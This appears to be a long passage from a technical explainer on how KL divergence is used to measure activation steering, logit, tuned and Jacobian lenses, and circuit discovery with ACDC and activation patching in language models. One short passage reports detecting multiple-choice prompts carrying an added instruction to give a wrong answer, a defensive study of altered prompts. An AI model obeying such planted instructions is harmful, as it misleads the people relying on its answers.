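The gradient ∇A(x) is the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Park and colleagues call it the dual coordinate, φ. Each prediction can therefore be described by either a hidden state or an average unembedding vector. In the toy model, the ablation changes the normalised state from (1.4, 0.2) to (1, 1) and φ from (1.131, −0.405) to (0.888, −0.305).

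These two descriptions give different midpoints between two predictions. One can average the hidden states, which Park and colleagues call primal interpolation, or average the values of φ, which they call dual interpolation.

Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.20, and another context swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Averaging the hidden states averages the logits, which gives each city about 0.24 and raises "the" to 0.53, because only "the" was reasonably likely in both contexts. Averaging φ gives each city 0.40 and leaves "the" at 0.20.

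Park and colleagues compare primal interpolation to AND and dual interpolation to OR. They prove that the primal midpoint minimises the average reverse divergence to the two original predictions, and the dual midpoint minimises the average forward divergence. In their example with an image model, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog.

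With a real vocabulary, dual interpolation mixes φ exactly but may only approximate a mixture of the two distributions. A model has far fewer hidden dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary, so there may be no hidden state that produces the exact mixture of probabilities. Of the predictions a hidden state can produce, the dual midpoint is then the closest to that mixture by forward divergence.

### Dual steering

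The same distinction applies to steering. Suppose researchers have trained a linear probe β, a vector whose dot product with the hidden state predicts whether the output will have some property, such as being in French. The usual method adds a multiple of β to the hidden state. Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds that multiple to φ instead.

Their argument fixes the probe's score at a chosen value c and asks which of the hidden states with that score produces the smallest KL(p||q). As the changed state x′ moves, the gradient of the divergence is φ(x′) − φ(x). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the score at c, so it has to be a multiple of β. The best new state therefore satisfies

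φ(x′) = φ(x) + tβ

for some number t. Minimising the Euclidean distance instead gives x′ = x + tβ, the usual method.

A small overall divergence does not by itself mean that unrelated predictions stayed the same. To connect the two, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the target property, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". They assume that the model divides the probability of every pair in the same proportion. The divergence then splits into two parts:

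KL(p||q) = S · KL(change in the proportion) + KL(change in everything else)

S is the original combined probability of all the pairs. If the probe's score fully determines the proportion, the first part is the same for every state with a score of c, so minimising the total also minimises the unwanted change.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A model may be undecided between "father" and "mother" but confident in "uncle" over "aunt". A probe trained on a limited set of examples may stop tracking the property once steering moves the hidden state away from those examples. The theorem also requires that a minimum exists. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may fail in practice and rely on experiments to show that the method still helps.

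Since φ is an average of unembedding vectors, it cannot leave the region that such averages cover. The method therefore takes many small steps in the hidden state, solving HΔx = εβ for each one. When the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, H is close to zero in most directions and the equation may have no usable solution. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H fixes this, but the steps then only approximate the path in the theorem.

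Park and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text and uses a softmax over a set of images. In Gemma, they steered verbs towards the third person, the past tense or the "-ing" form, and English words towards French. In MetaCLIP-2, they changed colours, shapes and objects. They tracked the combined probability of the pairs, the divergence among unrelated outputs and changes in how those outputs ranked.

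In the main comparisons, both methods reached the target, but dual steering preserved unrelated outputs better than the usual method. In one example, which steered Gemma from "maintain" towards "maintains", the usual method gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. When steering MetaCLIP-2 from a cat to a dog, the usual method temporarily ranked a picture containing both animals first.

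The usual method sometimes did well too. With a probe made from the average difference between hidden states, it often kept the pairs' combined probability constant and changed the unrelated distribution little, although it could still reorder the unrelated outputs. The language tests used contexts in which the three most probable tokens had the relevant property and together held at least 70% of the probability. These tests show how the method performs in clear cases, and only for changes to the last hidden state.

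### Steering at earlier layers and over whole responses

Most steering happens at earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to them with the matrix G. They first translate the probe into the earlier layer's coordinates, as g = Jᵀβ. They then look for the change δ that raises the probe's score by a fixed amount r, so that gᵀδ = r, with the smallest predicted divergence ½ δᵀGδ. If G is invertible, the answer is

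δ = r · G⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g)

G is usually not invertible, so in practice they add a small term to it. They take several steps and recalculate the direction as the hidden state moves.

The toy model shows why this can help. The shortest change that raises the first entry of the normalised state by 0.1 is (0.1, 0), which produces a divergence of about 0.0014 nats. The change with the smallest predicted divergence that raises the entry by the same amount is about (0.1, 0.24). It is more than twice as long but produces a divergence of only about 0.000025 nats.

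The second change in the example produces little divergence because it hardly alters the prediction. If a probe's score has little connection to the model's output, minimising the divergence will favour changes that raise the score without changing the behaviour. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to match them by their effect on the output. Wang and colleagues do this by adjusting each method until the target word forms reach the same share of probability.

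The experiments covered three kinds of verb change in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the median number of times higher the divergence among unrelated tokens was with each other method than with FishBack. The percentages are the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower divergence. Contrastive activation addition steers along the average difference between activations on contrasting examples.

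| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method using Euclidean length | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Best competing method in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The first row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of replacing Euclidean length with G. The benefit is moderate but consistent across the three models, and FishBack did worse in a sizeable minority of cases. The results for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers and use an approximation to G. All three tasks concern verb endings, where it is easy to list the tokens that should change, so Wang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about steering towards honesty or a writing style.

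Picozzi reports much larger benefits for steering with G. In his 11 models, Euclidean steering produced about 12 times as much divergence as steering with G a quarter of the way through the model, and 7 times as much at three quarters. His study matched smaller changes and used different targets, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MISVO, which adds a separate vector to the last hidden state at each position of a response. It adjusts these vectors to increase a reward, such as a score from a preference model, rather than using a probe or a fixed target. A penalty based on the Fisher matrix H discourages changes to the model's predictions.

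The method repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the vectors. It estimates the Fisher matrix at each position from the first batch of responses, before any steering, and keeps that estimate fixed. Entesari and colleagues put the steered model first in the divergence, as is common in reinforcement learning. For small changes, this order gives the same half-variance penalty as the forward direction.

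MISVO achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, which covered a preference task, a programming task and four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its responses were about as diverse and coherent as those from best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the best. The reward is calculated for the best response found during the search, so it does not measure how good a typical response from the final steered model would be.

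| | Dual steering | FishBack | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Last hidden state | Earlier layers | Last hidden state, at every position |
| What it aims for | A chosen probe score | A chosen probe score | A higher reward |
| Role of the Fisher matrix | Converts steps in φ into steps in the hidden state | Selects the direction with the smallest predicted divergence | Penalises changes to the predictions |
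| What it measures | Change in unrelated outputs | Change in unrelated outputs | Reward and response quality |

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula can greatly underestimate the divergence when a large intervention promotes an unlikely token. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 and its logit rises by 10. The formula gives 0.005 nats, but the token's probability rises to 0.69 and the true divergence is 1.16 nats. The formula can also overestimate the divergence. If the token starts at 0.5 and its logit rises by 10, the formula gives 12.5 nats, while the true value is 4.3.

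Entesari and colleagues also note that either the true divergence or the approximation can be larger. They prove that both are at most half the sum of the squared logit changes over the whole vocabulary. This bound holds for interventions of any size but is often too loose to be useful, and in the first example it is 50 nats.

Very small probabilities generally cause problems for the expansion, so Zhang assumes a minimum probability for every token when predictions are close to certain.

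At earlier layers, there is another error because the later layers transform large changes differently from small ones. Picozzi examined the third-order term of the divergence in Pythia-410M on four prompts. Accounting only for the softmax left an average error of 0.345, and including the curvature of the later layers reduced it to 0.018. An accurate correction at an earlier layer therefore requires more than the probabilities and the unembedding.

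The errors also affect comparisons between steering methods. Picozzi used G to predict how much more divergence Euclidean steering would cause than steering with G. Steering with G did cause less divergence, but the formula overstated its advantage more as the interventions grew. The measured advantage averaged 92% of the prediction at the smallest of three intervention sizes, 86% at the next and 76% at the largest.

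Dual steering and FishBack reduce the problem by taking many small steps and recalculating G after each one. Wang and colleagues argue that the best direction stays accurate for larger steps than the predicted divergence does. But many steps that each cause little divergence can still end far from the original next-token distribution, so the final divergence must be measured separately.

Steering one token in a response also changes the text the model sees at later positions. Entesari and colleagues prove that their fixed penalty gives nearly the right gradient when the steering vectors are small and the response length is fixed. One part of their error bound grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, and another adds up the squared norms of the steering vectors at all later positions. They state that the result does not guarantee accuracy for large interventions or rule out errors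 building up over many updates.

Full ablations and activation patches can easily be too large for the approximation to hold. In the GPT-2 experiment with synthetic activations, measurements near the starting point would not have predicted the sharp rise in the divergence farther away.

Computing the exact divergence requires only one extra run of the changed model, so researchers can use it to check the quadratic approximation. If the approximation holds, halving an intervention should cut the divergence to about a quarter. In the toy example, halving the logit changes reduces the divergence from 0.085 to 0.020 nats, a factor of 4.2. A factor far from four means the intervention is too large for the quadratic approximation.

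## How far is an intermediate layer from the final prediction?

The KL divergence can also compare a model's final prediction with the one an earlier layer would give if the model stopped there. The usual tool is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding W directly to h, the hidden state after some layer:

q = softmax( W · norm(h) )

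The reference p is the model's actual output, so KL(p||q) measures how far an intermediate layer's prediction q is from the final one. Researchers average it over many positions and plot it against the layer number. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own output, so the curve ends at zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that nostalgebraist found GPT-2's lens readings approached the output fairly steadily from layer to layer.

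### What the logit lens leaves out

The last hidden state is the intermediate hidden state h plus the sum of all later layers' outputs. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, which amounts to ablating every later layer at once. In the toy model, suppose the component that added (6, 0) was the whole last layer. The hidden state before it was (1, 1), and the logit lens gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the same distribution as the ablation. The prediction from that hidden state is therefore 0.085 nats from the final prediction.

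The lens normalises the hidden state afresh at each layer, so its readings don't simply add up from one layer to the next. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) separates a component's direct effect, which comes from what it writes, from its indirect effect, which comes from the change in the normalisation. In the toy model, the last layer directly adds 1.2 to the first entry of the normalised state. It also makes the hidden state longer, and dividing by the greater length lowers both entries by 0.8. A fall in the curve between two layers can reflect either effect.

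The logit lens leaves out the later layers, which does little harm if their outputs average to about zero. But a model may rely on a nonzero average as a fixed offset, and without it the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it normally receives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens also assumes that a layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the final layer.

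The lens fails badly on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, its tendency to favour certain tokens regardless of context. They averaged each token's probability over all positions, once for the lens and once for the final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though this version of the lens kept the model's last layer. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

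These figures compare average token frequencies, not individual predictions. Suppose that a model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in one context and the reverse in another, equally common context. A lens that swaps the two probabilities in each context has no bias, because each token averages 0.5 under both the lens and the model. Yet the lens's divergence from the model's output is 4.5 nats in each context. The 0.0068 bits therefore don't show that the two Pythia models make nearly the same predictions.

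A large bias is more informative, because averaging the distributions before comparing them cannot increase the divergence. The bias in GPT-Neo is about 2.8 to 3.5 nats, so the mean divergence at individual positions must be at least that large.

Because of this bias, Belrose and colleagues also caution against treating the sequence of logit lens readings as a belief that the model updates in response to evidence. A rational forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a direction that an observer can predict, but anyone who knows the logit lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers.

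### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the missing offset and the change of coordinates. It applies an affine map, a matrix A and an added vector b, before the normalisation and unembedding:

q = softmax( W · norm(Ah + b) )

Each layer has its own A and b. The vector b replaces the average output of the skipped layers, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The language model's weights stay fixed.

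Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average of KL(p||q), where p comes from the full model. The target is the model's output rather than the tokens that actually follow in the text, because a lens trained on those tokens could improve by learning things about language that the model had not learned. Its readings would then partly describe the lens. When the target is p, anything extra the lens learns increases the loss if it moves a reading away from p.

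Training a tuned lens starts from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a server with eight GPUs. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens. It also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

A lens could still match the output by relying on features that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which uses the KL divergence to rank directions in the hidden state. For a function f that turns a hidden state into a prediction, the influence of a direction is the average of

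KL( f(h) || f(h′) )

Here h′ is the hidden state after mean ablation, which replaces the component of h along that direction with its average over a dataset. (Optimal ablation instead uses the replacement that does the least damage.) The method first finds the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then repeatedly finds the most influential direction orthogonal to all those already found.

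The researchers next ablated the same directions in the model and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, which suggests that the later layers are somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

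A rank correlation compares the size of the effects but not which tokens gained or lost probability. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the part of the hidden state in the ten most influential directions with the same part from another input, and compared how the lens's and the model's log-probabilities changed. The changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The lens's readings at early layers are therefore a less reliable guide to how the model will respond to an intervention.

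Lenses also transferred fairly well to a fine-tuned model. Belrose and colleagues took the affine maps trained on LLaMA 13B and used them with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference between this lens and one trained on Vicuna itself. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens's divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna-trained lens.

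They concluded that fine-tuning had minimal effects on the representations the lens uses. The chat result supports this, but 0.3 bits per byte is about 0.8 nats per token at four bytes per token, which is not negligible. A researcher comparing small differences between layers should probably train a new lens.

The readings may also help detect unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for each possible answer at every layer and used standard outlier detectors to find the altered prompts. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But the lens may not have been necessary, because a method that measured distances between middle-layer activations was perfect on the same five tasks.

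### Does a high divergence mean the information is absent?

A hidden state can contain everything needed for the final prediction in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model holds (1, 7), and the later layers only swap the two entries, so the final hidden state is (7, 1), as before. The logit lens maps the earlier state to about (0.24, 0.37, 0.39), which is 0.49 nats from the final prediction. A tuned lens could learn the swap and reduce the divergence to zero.

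The tuned lens gives better evidence than the logit lens, but a high divergence still doesn't prove that the information is missing. Extracting the information may require a nonlinear calculation, or it may be at another position, from which a later attention head will copy it. A layer may also hold information that the model will use several tokens later and that may have little to do with the next token.

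The Jacobian lens targets this last kind of information. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the layers after h with a matrix J:

q = softmax( W · norm(Jh) )

J is the average Jacobian from that layer to the end of the model. The researchers take the derivatives of the final hidden states at the current and all later positions with respect to h, then average them over positions and a thousand prompts. J therefore describes what a direction in the hidden state tends to make the model output across many contexts, whereas the earlier matrix G used the Jacobian for one prediction in one context. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the example with the swapped entries, J is the matrix that swaps them.

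The output shows what content the model could put into words later. It looks like a next-token distribution, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading it as a prediction of the next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the logit lens as tracing predictions and the Jacobian lens as decoding "computational dispositions".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, then checked whether each lens ranked that concept among its top tokens.

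| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map applied to the hidden state | None | Affine map for each layer | Average Jacobian for each layer |
| How researchers obtain the map | Not needed | Training to minimise KL(p\|\|q) | Averaging derivatives |
| Divergence from the final output | Between the other two through most layers | Lowest | Highest through most layers |
| Recovery of intermediate concepts | Second | Worst | Best |

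The ranking by divergence is almost the reverse of the ranking by concepts recovered. A layer whose reading is far from the output can therefore contain information that the model later uses. However, the Jacobian lens gave noisy readings in roughly the first third of the model, and each of its vectors corresponds to a single token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write.

A concept can appear in a lens's reading without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction caused about twice the KL divergence of removing either of the other two lenses' directions. This advantage is unsurprising because the researchers define the Jacobian lens by how hidden states affect outputs.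 They also tried exchanging one intermediate concept for another, which was a more demanding test because the model had to give the answer that matched the new concept. These exchanges succeeded more often with the Jacobian lens's directions.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) separately checks the lens using a Bayes filter, a procedure that infers hidden states from a series of observations. It reports that the lens identified components associated with those hidden states without labels. This supports the method in a controlled setting, but is weaker evidence about whether its readings of a large language model are complete.

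### Does a low divergence mean the computation is finished?

Some evidence suggests that the depth at which a reading settles is related to the difficulty of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They compared it with the point in training at which Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same prompt. With the tuned lens, prompts that the model learned later tended to have a greater prediction depth on all 11 tasks reported. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, so the relationship was weak on some tasks.

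But a lens can give the right answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues tested a prompt whose answer was "red" and which required the model to identify Mars first. The Jacobian lens's top token was "color" at first, then "Mars" and finally "red". The tuned lens already gave "red" from layer 38, on a scale that numbers the layers from 0 to 100. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens detected early signs of what kind of token would come next and picked the most likely token of that kind.

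We cannot rule out from the readings alone that the model itself had computed a tentative answer early. But if changing the intermediate concept at a layer after 38 changes the answer, the model had not finished computing the answer by layer 38, no matter how close the reading there was to the output.

Part of a tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens can come from the vector b, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing b in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The lower divergence at those layers therefore came from a fixed correction, not from better use of the information in the hidden state.

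A useful baseline is the best prediction that ignores the input. For the forward divergence, this is the average of the model's final distributions over all positions. In the earlier example with two contexts, this average gives each token a probability of 0.5 and has a mean divergence of 0.64 nats, compared with 4.5 for the lens that swapped the contexts. A curve that falls from 4.5 to 0.64 could therefore reflect only a correction to the token frequencies. Only a value below the baseline shows that the reading depends usefully on the context.

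Even when a layer's prediction is accurate, later layers can still prepare information for later positions or turn a good prediction into a bad one. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models examples with incorrect answers before asking a question. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one. In such cases, layers whose predictions are closer to the final prediction are less accurate.

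### Two curves from recent studies

In *Lngram* (2026), Zheng, Xia and colleagues used a logit-lens curve to support a claim about model design. Lngram is a memory module that looks up stored vectors for short patterns in the hidden states, so that the other layers don't have to reconstruct common phrases. They compared two language models with about two billion parameters each, one with the module and one without.

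At layer 1, the model with Lngram had the higher KL(p||q), but its divergence then fell faster and stayed lower through most of the middle and later layers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that information relevant to the prediction emerged earlier, which increased the model's "effective depth" and left more layers for other computation.

The curve shows that the logit lens's readings approached the output at earlier layers. This could be because the model computed the prediction earlier, or because Lngram brought the coordinates of the middle layers closer to those of the unembedding. Each model was also measured against its own final distribution, so a difference in confidence between those distributions could shift the curve. Training a tuned lens on each model and comparing the results would help distinguish these explanations.

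As further evidence, Zheng and colleagues compared the models' activations using a similarity measure and found that many of the middle layers in the Lngram model matched layers two or three places deeper in the baseline. They also trained a 23-layer Lngram model, which averaged 52.1% on five tests, compared with 51.5% for the 24-layer baseline and 52.9% for the 24-layer Lngram model.

The shorter model did worse than the baseline on MMLU and PIQA. The drop on MMLU from 24.4% to 23.0% is hard to interpret because guessing would score about 25%. The comparison also lacks a 23-layer model without Lngram, which would show how much a single layer matters. The results support a modest benefit from Lngram, but the divergence curve doesn't establish that Lngram works by adding effective depth.

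*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses tuned lenses to study 26 protein language models from seven families. These models predict amino acids instead of words. The paper plots curves of divergence from the final output and top-1 agreement with it, both measured on 40 protein sequences.

The divergence from the final prediction generally fell only slightly at first and more clearly towards the later layers. The top amino acid often matched the final one from a fairly early layer. Siji and colleagues concluded that later layers mainly refine the model's confidence and make smaller updates.

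Together, the curves support the claim about confidence for models whose top prediction settles early. They give less support to the claim that late updates are small, because the divergence fell most clearly in the late layers. In the larger ESM2 models, top-1 agreement also rose most in the final layers, so those layers were still changing some top predictions.

Experiments that don't depend on a lens support the conclusion more strongly. When Siji and colleagues skipped late layers at some positions, the later computations at other positions usually changed little. This may be partly because late layers have fewer layers after them to influence. They also tested predictions from every layer on ProteinGym, a benchmark for the effects of mutations. In the larger ESM2 models, performance was already strong by the middle layers and improved little after that. The later layers still moved the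 predictions towards the final output, but most of that movement did not help with this task.

Other studies compare two inputs at the same layer instead of comparing each layer with the output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) did this for pairs of contexts containing an ambiguous word. The divergence between the logit-lens distributions increased with depth but was not closely related to the distance between the hidden states. In the final layers of Llama-3.2-3B, some divergence values were infinite or undefined, so the analysis used ranks instead of averages. Such values suggest limited numerical precision, and calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits usually avoids them.

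## How does the divergence identify and test the components behind a behaviour?

Researchers can use ablation and activation patching to search for a model's circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to produce some behaviour. The components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP processes each position separately.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test case. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, so later studies could compare their results with that circuit.

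### How ACDC builds a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. Every component can read what earlier components added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. The graph for GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

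ACDC needs clean prompts that produce the behaviour and corrupted prompts that do not. For IOI, a corrupted prompt uses three different names instead of repeating one, so there is no indirect object to identify. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves the activations. To remove the edge from component A to component B, it runs the model on the clean prompt but gives B the output that A produced on the corrupted prompt. Other components that read from A are unaffected unless ACDC has removed their edges from A too.

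The search then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every edge in place, so that the divergence from the full model is zero.
2. Take the component closest to the output and temporarily remove one of the edges into it.
3. Calculate KL(p||q), averaged over the prompts, where p comes from the full model and q from the graph without this edge and all those already removed.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
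5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move to the next component towards the input.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 nats and earlier removals have brought the divergence to 0.30. The procedure discards an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.33, because the increase is less than τ, but keeps the edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.37. It also discards any edge whose removal lowers the divergence.

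The threshold limits how much the divergence can rise when each edge is removed, but it doesn't limit the total rise. Conmy and colleagues also studied a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions, the "docstring" task. With a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges, and the resulting circuit's divergence from the full model was 1.2 nats, more than 12 times the threshold.

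The order of the search can also affect which circuit ACDC finds. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing the first raises the divergence only slightly, but the second then becomes essential. ACDC therefore keeps whichever head it tests last, and the finished circuit doesn't show that the other could have done the same work.

### Why not use a task score?

A search for the IOI circuit that maximises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", instead of minimising the KL divergence, can find a circuit that does the task better than the full model. The full model's average logit difference is 4.11, and Conmy and colleagues found small circuits that exceeded 15. Such a circuit leaves out heads that the model uses but that work against the correct answer. The KL divergence counts a departure from the model's output as an error even when it improves the answer.

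One could instead search for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable because the circuit's logit difference moved above and below the model's during the search, ranging from 1.5 to 5.0 in one early run. A component that raises the logit difference looks useful when the difference is too low and harmful when it is too high, so the result depends on when the search reaches that component.

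They compared the two objectives by checking whether ACDC recovered the edges of circuits researchers had found by hand. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) over a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is chance. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with task score |
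|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |

The KL divergence did much better than the task score on two tasks and about equally well on the third. The paper's text states that the task score did better on docstring, but its table contradicts this. A task score can still work well at a particular threshold. A run that used the task score produced the paper's best-known result, a greater-than circuit whose 68 edges all belonged to the manual circuit.

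A circuit can closely match a manual one without reproducing the behaviour. The 34-edge docstring circuit closely resembled the manual circuit, but on average both gave wrong variable names higher logits than the correct name. Their mean logit differences were −1.7 and −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The manual IOI circuit did its task well, with a logit difference of 3.24, but its KL divergence from the full model was still 0.44 nats.

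### Changes that the divergence cannot tell apart

The KL divergence measures change across the whole output distribution, but it does not show whether a component helps or hurts the task. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.40 and "John" 0.10, with the rest going to other tokens. The table shows three possible results of removing a component.

| | Mary | John | Others | KL(p\|\|q) | Logit difference |
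|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Removal favours Mary | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 2.20 |
| Removal favours John | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.69 |
| Removal makes any name less likely | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.144 | 1.39 |

The first two removals have opposite effects on the task but the same divergence. The last removal has by far the largest divergence, although it doesn't change the model's choice between the two names. The component removed there helps the model predict that a name comes next, which is a different behaviour from choosing the right name.

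*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a trade-off in using the KL divergence. The divergence penalises deviations in both directions, so it can help find components that reduce performance, but it also picks up variation that researchers may not care about.

The manual circuit for IOI includes two "negative" heads that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC never found them when its objective was the logit difference. It did find them when the objective was the KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold of about 0.004, at which it also kept many heads outside the manual circuit.

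### Which heads does each metric find?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the metrics head by head. They worked in the opposite direction to ACDC, restoring a single head's clean output during a run on a corrupted prompt. They measured the effect of restoring the head as

KL(p||corrupted) − KL(p||patched)

where p is the output on the clean prompt. This difference has a sign, unlike a single divergence. It is positive when restoring the head brings the whole output closer to the clean one, which usually but not always means that the head supports the correct answer.

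They corrupted the second mention of the subject ("John" in the example) in two ways. Token replacement swapped it for the other name, which also swapped the correct answer. Gaussian noise added large random numbers to its embedding. They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted the head as detected if its average was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

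| Corruption | Metric | Heads with a positive effect | Heads with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
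| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With token replacement, the KL divergence and the logit difference identified exactly the same heads. The probability metric missed head 11.10 because the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, barely more than the fall of 0.027 required for detection.

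With noise, the metrics gave different results. The KL divergence missed heads 8.10 and 9.9, and it gave a negative effect to head 0.10, which earlier work had found to help with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism. Three "name mover" heads normally attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. With noise, they divided their attention almost equally between the two names. Restoring the heads that normally direct them repaired only about half of the damage to the logit difference, compared with all of it under token replacement.

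All six combinations missed two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 10.0. Corrupting the first mentions of both names instead, and leaving the second mention of the subject unchanged, made all three detectable with either the KL divergence or the logit difference, under both corruption methods. Only the logit difference also detected the two negative heads. A head that was missed may still have had an effect, because the cut-off depends on the spread of effects across all heads, and a few very large effects raise it.

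Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement with the logit difference, and consider the KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, but warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so the damage can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement. They therefore recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. They regard the KL divergence as a good metric for comparing full outputs.

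The direction of patching determines what the experiment tests. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a behaviour needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A divergence near zero after corrupting a component can therefore mean that another component substitutes for it.

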